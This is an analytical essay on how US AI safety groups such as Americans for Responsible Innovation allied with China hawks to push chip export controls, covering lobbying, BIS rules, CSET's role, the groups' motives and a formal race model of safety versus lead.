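# AI Safety Groups and the China Argument in Washington

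## Who are the safety groups and the China hawks, and what do chip controls do?

AI safety groups are organizations that lobby or campaign mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI systems that escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. From 2024 to 2026, several of these groups in Washington also campaigned to keep the most advanced American computer chips out of China. Their allies were China hawks, meaning lawmakers, officials and analysts who want the United States to confront or contain China. Their main opponent was Nvidia, which designs most of these chips. The two sides fought over chip controls, the US export rules that ban or require licenses for sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China and some other countries.

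### The safety groups

Brad Carson, a former congressman and undersecretary of the Army, and Eric Gastfriend, a health technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. Chip controls were on its agenda from its public launch in March 2024, when *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) named three areas of work: current harms such as algorithmic bias, national security "including export controls and national competitiveness", and emerging risks. The group's statement of purpose, *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, lists "maintaining America's lead" among ten principles, along with "regulating according to risk" and "avoiding regulatory capture".

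ARI takes no money from for-profit corporations or foreign entities. Its donors include the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying disclosures. Under its old name, it recommended $3 million over two years for ARI, and Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. That category is probably the best reason to count ARI as a safety group, since ARI describes itself much more broadly. Coefficient Giving has long drawn suspicion in Washington. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that it was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

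ARI hired lobbyists with inside knowledge of Congress. Its lobbying disclosure for the third quarter of 2024 lists Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, a former White House budget official (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). ARI has also used at least one outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs. The parent organization started in 2022 and became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When the Action Fund endorsed a bill to require location verification (a technical means of checking that an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be), it wrote about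 smuggling, Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs, but did not mention extinction. It put the number of advanced chips diverted to China in 2024 at an estimated 140,000. According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with extinction risks, recommended $772,000 for the Action Fund in 2025.

Smaller organizations also lobbied on chips. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed by chief executive Brendan Steinhauser, lists four chip bills along with bills on chatbots and AI's effect on jobs. Allegiance Strategies (2026), a consulting firm, reported lobbying on chip bills for the American Security Fund, a nonprofit for AI safety and biosecurity. Starr's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers an organization with an address in Dover, Delaware. Its lobbyists, including former Republican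 congressman Chris Stewart, worked in the same quarter on at least four bills to tighten chip controls and on bills for AI risk evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The reason stated on the form for all of this work, including the chip bills, is "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence".

Some other groups come up often but fit less well. Encode, which began as a youth movement, is a safety group, but its disclosure for the second quarter of 2025 lists no chip bill (Encode AI, 2025). The disclosure covers child protection online, military AI reliability and preemption, meaning a federal law that blocks states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. The Center for AI Policy is also a safety group by purpose, and its three lobbyists worked on what Legis1 describes as existential AI threats. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a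 think tank that publishes research, including some on how location verification could work. Lobbyists for the groups above can use that research in meetings, but the institute does not run campaigns for bills.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a company with products to sell, though its positions overlap with those of the safety groups. It backs chip controls strongly enough that it quit a trade association over them in September 2026, according to Curi's *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026). It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and stronger oversight and has ties to three political action committees. By June 2026 that organization claimed to have raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic also spends far more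 on its own lobbying than the safety groups do, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Organization | Kind | Quarter | Lobbying spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Safety group | Q3 2024 | $230,000 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Center for AI Policy | Safety group | Q2 2025 | $74,165 | Legis1 |
| Encode | Safety group | Q2 2025 | $50,000 | Encode AI |
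| American Security Fund | Safety group | Q2 2026 | $30,000, to one outside firm | Allegiance Strategies |
| Anthropic | AI company | Q2 2026 | nearly $2 million | Axios |

The table compares different quarters, so it is useful only for orders of magnitude. On the other side, Nvidia ran a $10 million lobbying campaign for chip sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Groups this small could not outspend Nvidia, so they needed allies who already had votes.

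### The China hawks

The best-known hawks in Congress sit on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which the House created in 2023. It holds hearings and publishes investigations but cannot send bills to the floor, so chip bills go through other committees, mainly House Foreign Affairs. The Select Committee's chairman is John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican. He and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then its top Democrat, together pressed the Biden administration to limit chip exports to dozens of countries, according to Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025). One typical committee report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, examines the companies that sell chipmaking machines. It found that four of the five big toolmakers got 45% of their combined China revenue in 2022–2024 from Chinese firms now under US restrictions.

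Party doesn't reliably predict who is a hawk on chips. In January 2025 Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the leading Republican and the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, both warned against the Biden limits, arguing, as Nvidia did, that strict controls would cede ground to China. By November 2026 Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Elizabeth Warren, a leading progressive Democrat, were both pushing for tighter controls, and Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a bipartisan "eruption" of anger at Nvidia.

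Outside Congress, the China hawks include three organizations that matter for the bills. American Compass, a conservative group founded by Oren Cass, wants Republicans to put domestic industry ahead of free trade. Heritage Action is the lobbying arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation. FDD Action is the counterpart of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on China and Iran. At an FDD Action briefing in April 2026, the analyst Craig Singleton summed up the argument as "In the AI race, compute is power." Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. None of these organizations exists to reduce risks from AI, and they would want chip controls even if AI were perfectly safe.

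### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. Under the current rules, a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license to be shipped to China. BIS first set such limits in October 2022 and changed the parameters a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the 2023 revision also extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

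Whether an exporter can get a license depends on the policy the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to review applications. BIS almost always rejects applications under a "presumption of denial" but may well approve them under "case-by-case" review. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These chips include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Under the rule's conditions, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test the goods, and the buyer must screen who uses them remotely.

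Enforcement is the weakest part of the system. According to FDD Action, smuggling networks and shell companies divert chips, BIS lacks technical staff, and companies can treat civil fines as a cost of doing business. BIS can cut a firm off from controlled American goods by putting it on the Entity List, but only if officials choose to. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts press reports that Commerce paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce listed the company only in November 2026, after the affair had become a public scandal.

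Chinese developers could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in data centers in third countries, and until November 2026 the rules did little to stop this. The new rule, summarized in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a license for chips that the exporter knows will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 H200s, which is a lot for a university but very little for a frontier AI developer. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion.

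### Why the defense bill

The executive branch made all of these changes quickly. The January rule took effect the day it was published, and the law lets BIS skip the usual public comment period. An administration can therefore loosen the controls in January and tighten them in November, as this one did, and the next can do the reverse. Supporters of a statute want the controls to last beyond any one administration's preferences.

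Few bills on a technical subject get floor time in both chambers. The National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy law, does, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so lawmakers attach other measures to it. The House and Senate each write a version, committee leaders add a bundle of agreed amendments (the "managers' package"), and negotiators then settle the differences between the two texts. A chip measure that could never get a vote of its own can pass as part of the defense bill. Negotiators can also drop it from the final text without anyone having to vote against it, which is why the trade association that Anthropic left wrote to the Armed Services committees asking them to remove three chip bills. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers over chips, passed as part of a defense bill.

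### Why people worried about AI risk feared a race

Suppose two developers are close to building a very capable and possibly dangerous system, and each could spend another six months testing it. If the tests prevent a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including the rival, but only the developer that waits risks falling behind. Each therefore has a reason to test less than it would if it were alone, and each knows the other does too. This can lead to catastrophe even if neither developer is reckless or malicious.

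The same reasoning applies to countries. Drawing on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics, Winter-Levy (2024) wrote in *The AI Export Dilemma* that the contest between the United States and China was already giving both sides stronger incentives to "cut corners", and that each further country with the chips to compete would leave less room for testing. People who feared this could draw opposite conclusions. One was to keep the number of competitors small and the American lead (how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones) long enough for American developers to slow down without falling behind. On this view, chip controls give safety work more time. The other was to make the contest less bitter, through agreements or at least less talk of victory. On this view, a campaign to deny China chips may well make things worse.

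Time is only useful if somebody spends it on safety, however. A longer lead does not oblige any company to test anything.

### What would count as gain, and what as harm

Oversight here means binding duties on AI developers, such as testing, disclosure, incident reporting or government review. Even a very good chip control is not oversight in this sense, because it binds Nvidia, its customers and data center owners but leaves American developers free to train whatever they like. The best evidence that the alliance has advanced oversight would be a developer's duty written into law. The next best would be hawks who got to know the safety groups through the chip fight and then voted for such duties or against preemption. Friendly statements and joint letters are much weaker evidence, because lawmakers risk nothing by offering them.

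The harm is harder to identify. Not every argument against selling chips to China relies on the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are racing to advanced AI and that the winner gains lasting dominance. Someone can oppose helping the Chinese military simulate missiles without believing that either country is about to win a race, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's endorsement does not rely on the narrative. ARI comes closer to relying on it. When Carson argued in 2025 for a bill to give American buyers priority for chips, he began from the premise "If we want our labs to develop the best AI", as MacKenzie quotes him in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*.

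The phrase "win the AI race" was already common. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, uses it to describe what Washington wants. Hawks like Scissors and Wong need no encouragement from safety groups to talk this way. A rise in race talk during these years is therefore weak evidence against the alliance. The evidence would be stronger if officials used the race to justify refusing oversight and relied on the safety groups' arguments to do so, or if lawmakers who had doubted the claim from a defense contractor believed it from people whose job was to warn about AI.

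## Why did safety groups take up China arguments?

People worried about AI risk had worked on chip policy for almost five years before ARI existed. Some of the most influential were at first suspicious of technology races. According to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, warned in 2017 that such races raise safety risks. By 2025, Anthropic was arguing for a long American lead over China, and ARI was asking the Commerce Department to help keep America ahead. The November 2024 election explains some of this change, but much of it happened earlier and inside the government.

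### A think tank for the national security world

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence community. Before that he had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

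In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), Open Philanthropy explained why it funded the center. It thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It feared that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make accidents and arms races much worse, and hoped that well-informed advisers would make officials more careful. It also worried that the new center might draw attention to AI and lead to regulation too early.

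China was always going to be a large part of the center's work, even though none of this reads like a plan to contain China and the grant description doesn't mention chips or export controls. Among the founding staff, William Hannas had been a leading analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA, and Helen Toner had left Open Philanthropy and lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. Open Philanthropy gave the center another $8 million in January 2021 and almost $39 million that August, bringing its total to about $102 million. Dewey Murdick, by then the director, told the student newspaper, The Hoya, that the first money had been a risk and the new money was "validation" of the center's influence on policy (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*).

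CSET's researchers focused on chips because of a fairly simple argument. An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the machines that make the best ones. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, counted five in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*: three American, one Dutch and one Japanese. A few allied governments could therefore hold back China's whole chip industry if they acted together.

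Carrick Flynn, who had come to CSET from the same Oxford circle as Matheny, published recommendations on export controls for AI in February 2020. That September Matheny told the House Budget Committee that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Saif Khan, the CSET researcher who wrote most often on the subject, told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. He also asked the government to look for ways to work with China and avoid "races to the bottom". Khan was therefore already combining the two parts of the later argument, keeping a lead and avoiding a dangerous race, and he didn't treat them as opposites.

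The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, also promoted the idea. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its fifteen members included Matheny and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips.

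Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021, where he was head of the national security division of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and a deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security. Khan joined the National Security Council in April 2021 as a director for technology. Matheny left in July 2022, three months before the controls came out, to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the government.

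### What the October 2022 controls did, and why

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published two rules, summarized in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a license to send China the most advanced computing chips, or to send certain other goods for use in a Chinese supercomputer.

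The rules also targeted China's ability to make such chips itself. A supplier needed a license to sell to any Chinese factory that made logic chips of an advanced design at 16 nanometers or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometers or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. BIS would usually deny licenses for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals. Americans also needed a license to help such a factory with their own labor.

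BIS could regulate chips that no American company had designed or built, because chip factories everywhere depend on American technology. McGuire says his colleagues borrowed this approach from the first Trump administration, which had used it in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. They applied it to all of China, but only for certain kinds of chips.

In public, BIS justified the rules by pointing to the Chinese state's use of the technology for weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Sullivan (2022) had given a broader reason in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That went further than the commission,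 which had asked for a lead of at least two generations. At a briefing on October 13, BIS officials tied the new rules to Sullivan's speech, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

Sullivan also said the sanctions on Russia earlier that year proved that, besides preventing harm, export controls could impose costs on an adversary and wear down its forces over time. Those aims are very different from buying time to test AI.

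Officials were thinking about AI more than the press release suggests. McGuire says the administration had a theory in 2021 and 2022 that the "scaling laws" would hold, meaning that models would keep getting much better as developers used more compute. Some of his colleagues were completely convinced, he thought it a strong possibility, and everyone agreed that the controls were worth having either way. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on the National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, gave a similar account in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said large language models were "a big focus", but nuclear weapons modeling was the easiest thing for people to understand at the time. ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022.

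These officials therefore shared a forecast with the people at CSET, but it isn't clear that they shared the same fear. When the podcast's host asked McGuire how his team had ranked the risks from AI, he talked about military logistics, battlefield decisions, cyberattacks and the economic benefits of leading in AI, but didn't mention AI systems escaping human control.

### Did longtermists drive the policy?

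In Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), the writer Jacob Davis called longtermists "key players" in Biden's decision to impose the controls. Longtermists believe that protecting the far future is a key moral priority, and many consider AI the greatest threat to it. Longtermism developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement's largest funder was Open Philanthropy. In 2024, Davis went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, writing that the controls looked as if CSET had "carefully directed" them.

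Davis's evidence was mostly about who had worked where, but it amounted to more than guilt by association. Matheny, Khan and Flynn had publicly argued for controls much like the ones that followed, and two of them had then taken White House jobs with responsibility for the subject. But Davis made the network look larger than it was by counting Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017 and joined CSET only in February 2022. Wolf's interest in export rules is unlikely to have come from longtermists. Davis also dated the commission's recommendation on chips to 2019, two years too early, which made CSET's part in events seem to start sooner.

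Effective altruists who answered the first article online conceded more than one might expect. One critic rejected its economics, pointing out that China had perhaps a tenth of the chip market and that the controls had not devastated anyone else's supply, but agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and found the rise in tension with China "fairly concerning". The critic thought that whether CSET's contribution was good depends on how much risk one believes AI poses.

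The longest argument was about Schmidt. Several people objected that he had never professed longtermism and seemed to see AI as an earlier generation saw the atomic bomb, as something dangerous that America should have before its rivals. Another participant found this objection too convenient. He argued that if influential people keep doing harm in the name of AI risk, the movement that spread the worry should think worse of itself, whatever those people call themselves. That seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't show who caused the October rules.

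The officials' own accounts mostly point to other causes. Chhabra credits Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under Trump, with starting the fight over technology in 2018 and 2019, and says he inherited that work. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, the former national security adviser says competition with China was one of the few subjects he decided to handle himself, and that he created a new directorate for technology and national security. On The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the approach as "compete like hell" while keeping the rivalry from becoming a conflict. Companies had an interest too. Palantir and Scale AI were using the Chinese threat to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget in these years, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

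Officials have reasons to present a policy as their own, so this testimony isn't neutral. But it fits the record of the Huawei rule, which the Trump administration wrote without help from Biden's advisers. Without CSET, the Biden administration would probably still have tightened controls on Chinese technology, perhaps company by company. Based on the evidence, I think the CSET people supplied much of the focus on compute for AI and some of the technical detail, but the wish to hold China back predated them.

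Jacobin has since shifted its emphasis. Its 2026 piece *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* is about how Silicon Valley uses the Chinese threat to shield itself from efforts to rein in its power.

### Two essays that joined the arguments

In 2019, Open Philanthropy treated the pursuit of superiority as a danger. Two essays in 2024 gave readers who feared AI a reason to want superiority, at least for a while.

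Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated from past gains in compute and algorithms and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argued that such systems could speed up their own development and soon produce superintelligence, which would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He thought China could still catch up by stealing models from poorly guarded American labs and building enough computing power. He therefore wanted the labs to have much tighter security and the democracies to hold a large lead.

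The last step of the argument is the familiar point that a country with a long lead can slow down to work on safety. A two-year lead leaves time for safety work that a two-month lead doesn't. A reader who cares only about the lead, or only about safety, therefore gets both.

Amodei made a related proposal that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. Eventually, the other countries would gain more by joining than by competing. Chhabra later put Anthropic's position more simply, saying that hardware would be the American advantage for several years and that "we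 shouldn't try to make this a close race".

The two men wrote for different readers, but both used words that a China hawk could accept without caring about runaway AI. Ivanka Trump promoted Aschenbrenner's essays before the election. This was one of the few encouraging signs for people trying to get a Republican administration to take AI risk seriously.

### After the November 2024 election

Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which among other things required developers to report on their most powerful models. On November 7, two days after the election, the Center for AI Policy, a safety group, published a forecast titled *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). Its staff expected competition with China to become a central theme of AI policy. They also expected very little federal oversight, so any work on safety would have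 to come from states, other countries and the companies themselves.

The Center for AI Policy adapted its language quickly. When the new administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, the group again proposed that outsiders check developers' systems, but it now called these checks "mandatory national security audits".

Other advocates gave one another similar advice after the election. One long memo for safety projects recommended "leaning into" common ground with American national interests. It advised them to treat fit with US security and economic interests as a moderate priority, and at least to avoid proposals that openly went against those interests. It predicted that international treaties would make no progress under Trump.

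Chip smuggling was the safety groups' leading example of common ground with Republicans. Better tracking would keep chips out of China, which Republicans wanted. It would also help the government learn to track compute, which any future system of oversight would need. The groups believed in this second benefit, but a Republican office could support tracking for the first alone.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, offered a different kind of encouragement in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. He complained that the Biden administration had mixed those risks up with bias, the environment and much else, which had convinced many Republicans that AI safety was a progressive cause. As an example, he cited federal guidance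 that told AI developers to consult environmental groups, among others, about what might go wrong. He thought that if Republicans could be persuaded that the worst risks deserved study, they might hire good technical people and let them do the work.

Ball asked whether safety advocates could "forge narrow and tactical alliances on specific issues", but he didn't suggest China as one. He wanted them to drop the rest of the progressive agenda, which a group could do without adopting anyone's foreign policy. He also offered them little. He supported research and testing, but thought catastrophic risk was still mostly theoretical and didn't justify imminent strict regulation.

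After Vice President Vance disavowed AI safety in Paris in February 2025, Anton Leicht gave a much gloomier account in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. In 2023, he argued, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it, which let the experts add their own warnings. By 2025, politicians thought they understood AI, and they also knew which experts had supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Republicans, he thought, now saw safety as Democratic enough to punish, while Democrats didn't care about it enough to defend it.

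This left the movement with few ways to influence politicians. Voters told pollsters that they supported AI rules but didn't rank them among their priorities. No party had adopted the cause. Quiet bipartisan deals remained possible, but only for measures that required little sacrifice from either side, which ruled out limits on American developers.

Leicht wrote that advocates had already added "hawkish export controls" to their platform without shedding their political baggage, and that Republicans would notice if the same people came back with the same agenda in the name of security. He told the movement to decide what it was prepared to give up, and asked whether it could keep its worries about race dynamics while claiming to be about national security. So by early 2025, one of the field's sharper strategists had concluded that adopting chip controls to gain access was not worthwhile unless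 the groups also changed much more.

### What Brad Carson said in public and at length

ARI became interested in export controls eight months before Trump's victory, so the election can't have caused that interest. After the election, ARI changed how often it spoke about them and in what terms.

ARI's campaign against the H20 shows how it argued in public. Nvidia had designed the chip for China to comply with the Biden administration's export limits, and Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports* quotes Carson in April 2025 calling China "dead set on outpacing the U.S. on AI development". Carson argued that chips were the bottleneck and that maintaining it would keep America at the front of AI innovation. ARI also told the administration that a ban would give it leverage in the trade war. Commerce restricted the chip a few days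 later. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s* quotes Gastfriend praising the decision as right for anyone who wants "America to lead the world on AI". Neither statement mentioned dangerous AI systems or rules for American developers.

The following month Carson spoke to a room of technical researchers and policy people and sounded quite different. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, Carson (2025) went through questions he hadn't been able to settle, including what it would mean to win a race with China. He said people usually speak of past arms races with regret, as expensive and foolish efforts that left many dead and gained nothing. Yet the race framework had taken hold in both parties. He called it "the strongest argument one can make against reasonable guardrails" for American AI, and compared it to the use of China's emissions as an excuse for American inaction on climate change.

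He was unsure about chip controls too. Some experts had told him that China would need 15 or 20 years to replace the Western chip supply chain, and if they were right, the case for controls was strong. He had also heard the argument that Huawei would fill any gap Nvidia left. He said he had no good answer about China's real capabilities. ARI's press releases did not reflect its president's doubts.

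In other interviews Carson has leaned further toward restraint. Daniel Faggella introduced *Brad Carson*, his interview with Carson for The Trajectory about US-China relations, by saying that Carson's focus was "responsibility, understanding, and restraint" and that fear itself could become a strategic liability. Carson has argued elsewhere that the most dangerous idea about AI is that nobody can stop it. As counterexamples, he cites the voluntary halt that biologists called on some genetic engineering in the 1970s and the West's control of the chips that AI runs on.

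The last example helps reconcile what Carson told the researchers with what his group's press releases said. If he sees chips as proof that governments can restrain AI and as something to bargain with, he can want to keep them from China without wanting a race. But the releases left out the restraint and kept the part about leading the world, even though he knew at the time that the race narrative did harm. He told the researchers that this same premise was blocking oversight at home.

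### Belief, access, a common enemy and money

Sincere belief in chip controls explains more than critics tend to acknowledge. CSET's researchers argued for the controls before there was much political reward for it, and ARI argued for them before the election. ARI also kept its position when doing so risked the White House's goodwill. In July 2025, after Nvidia announced that the administration would let it sell the H20 to China after all, ARI organized a letter against the sales.

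Anthropic's motives are harder to determine. In September 2025 it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, and lost customers as a result. Chhabra cited national security, but he also mentioned the risk that Chinese firms would copy Anthropic's models and compete with American companies. Anthropic's security concerns may be sincere even though the policy also protects its business.

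The wish for access to Republicans is the best documented motive, because advocates put it in writing. Hiring also suggests it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, came from Republican campaigns, and Starr's lobbyists include a former Republican congressman. Perhaps the clearest sign is who signed the July letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which the group publicized in *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*. The signatories include Pottinger, Oren Cass of American Compass and David Feith, another former National Security Council official. Republican offices already trusted these men on China, and would have been much less receptive to a letter from AI researchers about extinction. The wish for access explains ARI's choice of words and partners better than it explains the group's position, which was older.

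Safety groups appear to have taken up export controls before Nvidia became an enemy they shared with China hawks. Nvidia resisted the Biden limits in January 2025, ten months after Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had put export controls on its agenda. The fight surely gave safety groups and hawks a reason to stay together. But Nvidia was an odd enemy for a movement that wanted oversight of AI developers, and ARI's chip campaign put it on the developers' side. ARI argued that federal policy should give American AI developers and allied countries priority for chips, and every one of those developers wanted more chips. No safety group in this period gave weakening the chip industry as a reason for its campaign, so this motive has the least direct evidence.

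Critics' preferred explanation is funders' priorities, and the grants are large. Besides the $102 million for CSET and $3 million for ARI, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion after he took over there. In Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Open Philanthropy praised his earlier work at CSET and in the White House, and it wanted more work like what he had done in government.

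A funder can shape a field without giving instructions, by choosing whom to support. Matheny held his views on technology and survival before Open Philanthropy backed CSET, and Carson brought his own from the Pentagon. The money influenced the field by letting such people hire staff and be heard, but that doesn't show that anyone took up chip controls to please a donor. Showing that would take a grant agreement or private message in which a donor asked for the policy, or a group that changed its position when the money came. No such evidence has become public. Even less is known about the smaller groups' motives, because lobbying forms list bills and fees but usually not the reasons for lobbying.

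## Can keeping chips from China make AI safer?

The safety case for chip controls consists of four claims. A longer American lead would let American developers slow down and test without falling behind. An agreement would be easier to negotiate with fewer developers at the frontier. Location verification, meant to catch smugglers, could later help check compliance with such an agreement. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, would take longer to reach everyone else.

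In early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, a ChinaTalk interviewer asked Dario Amodei how he had come to support export controls after warning about races for years. Amodei answered that if the two countries were neck and neck, each would rationally keep pushing. Opponents of American safety laws were already arguing that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". But if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. Holding a rival back allows a country to stay ahead without losing time for care, as it would by speeding up. Amodei offered his argument as a best guess and said the effort might be futile.

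### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show when a lead makes the leader more careful. In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

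A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity, which measures how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as careful as it can while still winning. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety below the leader's by more than the capability gap. So if the leader's safety is s and the gap is Δ, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the rival. If the rival holds back instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to a rival with enmity e. Overtaking pays only if s − Δ is more than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s being more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the rival,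 and no further:

Leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, with an invented gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to it (0.4 × 0.5), so it has nothing to gain by cutting. If chip controls widen the gap to 0.3 and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6. But if the controls also make the rival more hostile and enmity rises to 0.9, the leader's safety falls to 0.33, below the original 0.4.

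In that last case, the gap grew by 50% and enmity by 80%. Controls make the leader safer only if they widen the gap by a larger percentage than they raise enmity. With a gap of 0.3, the break-even enmity is 0.75. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader is already taking every precaution, so widening the gap further does not make it any safer.

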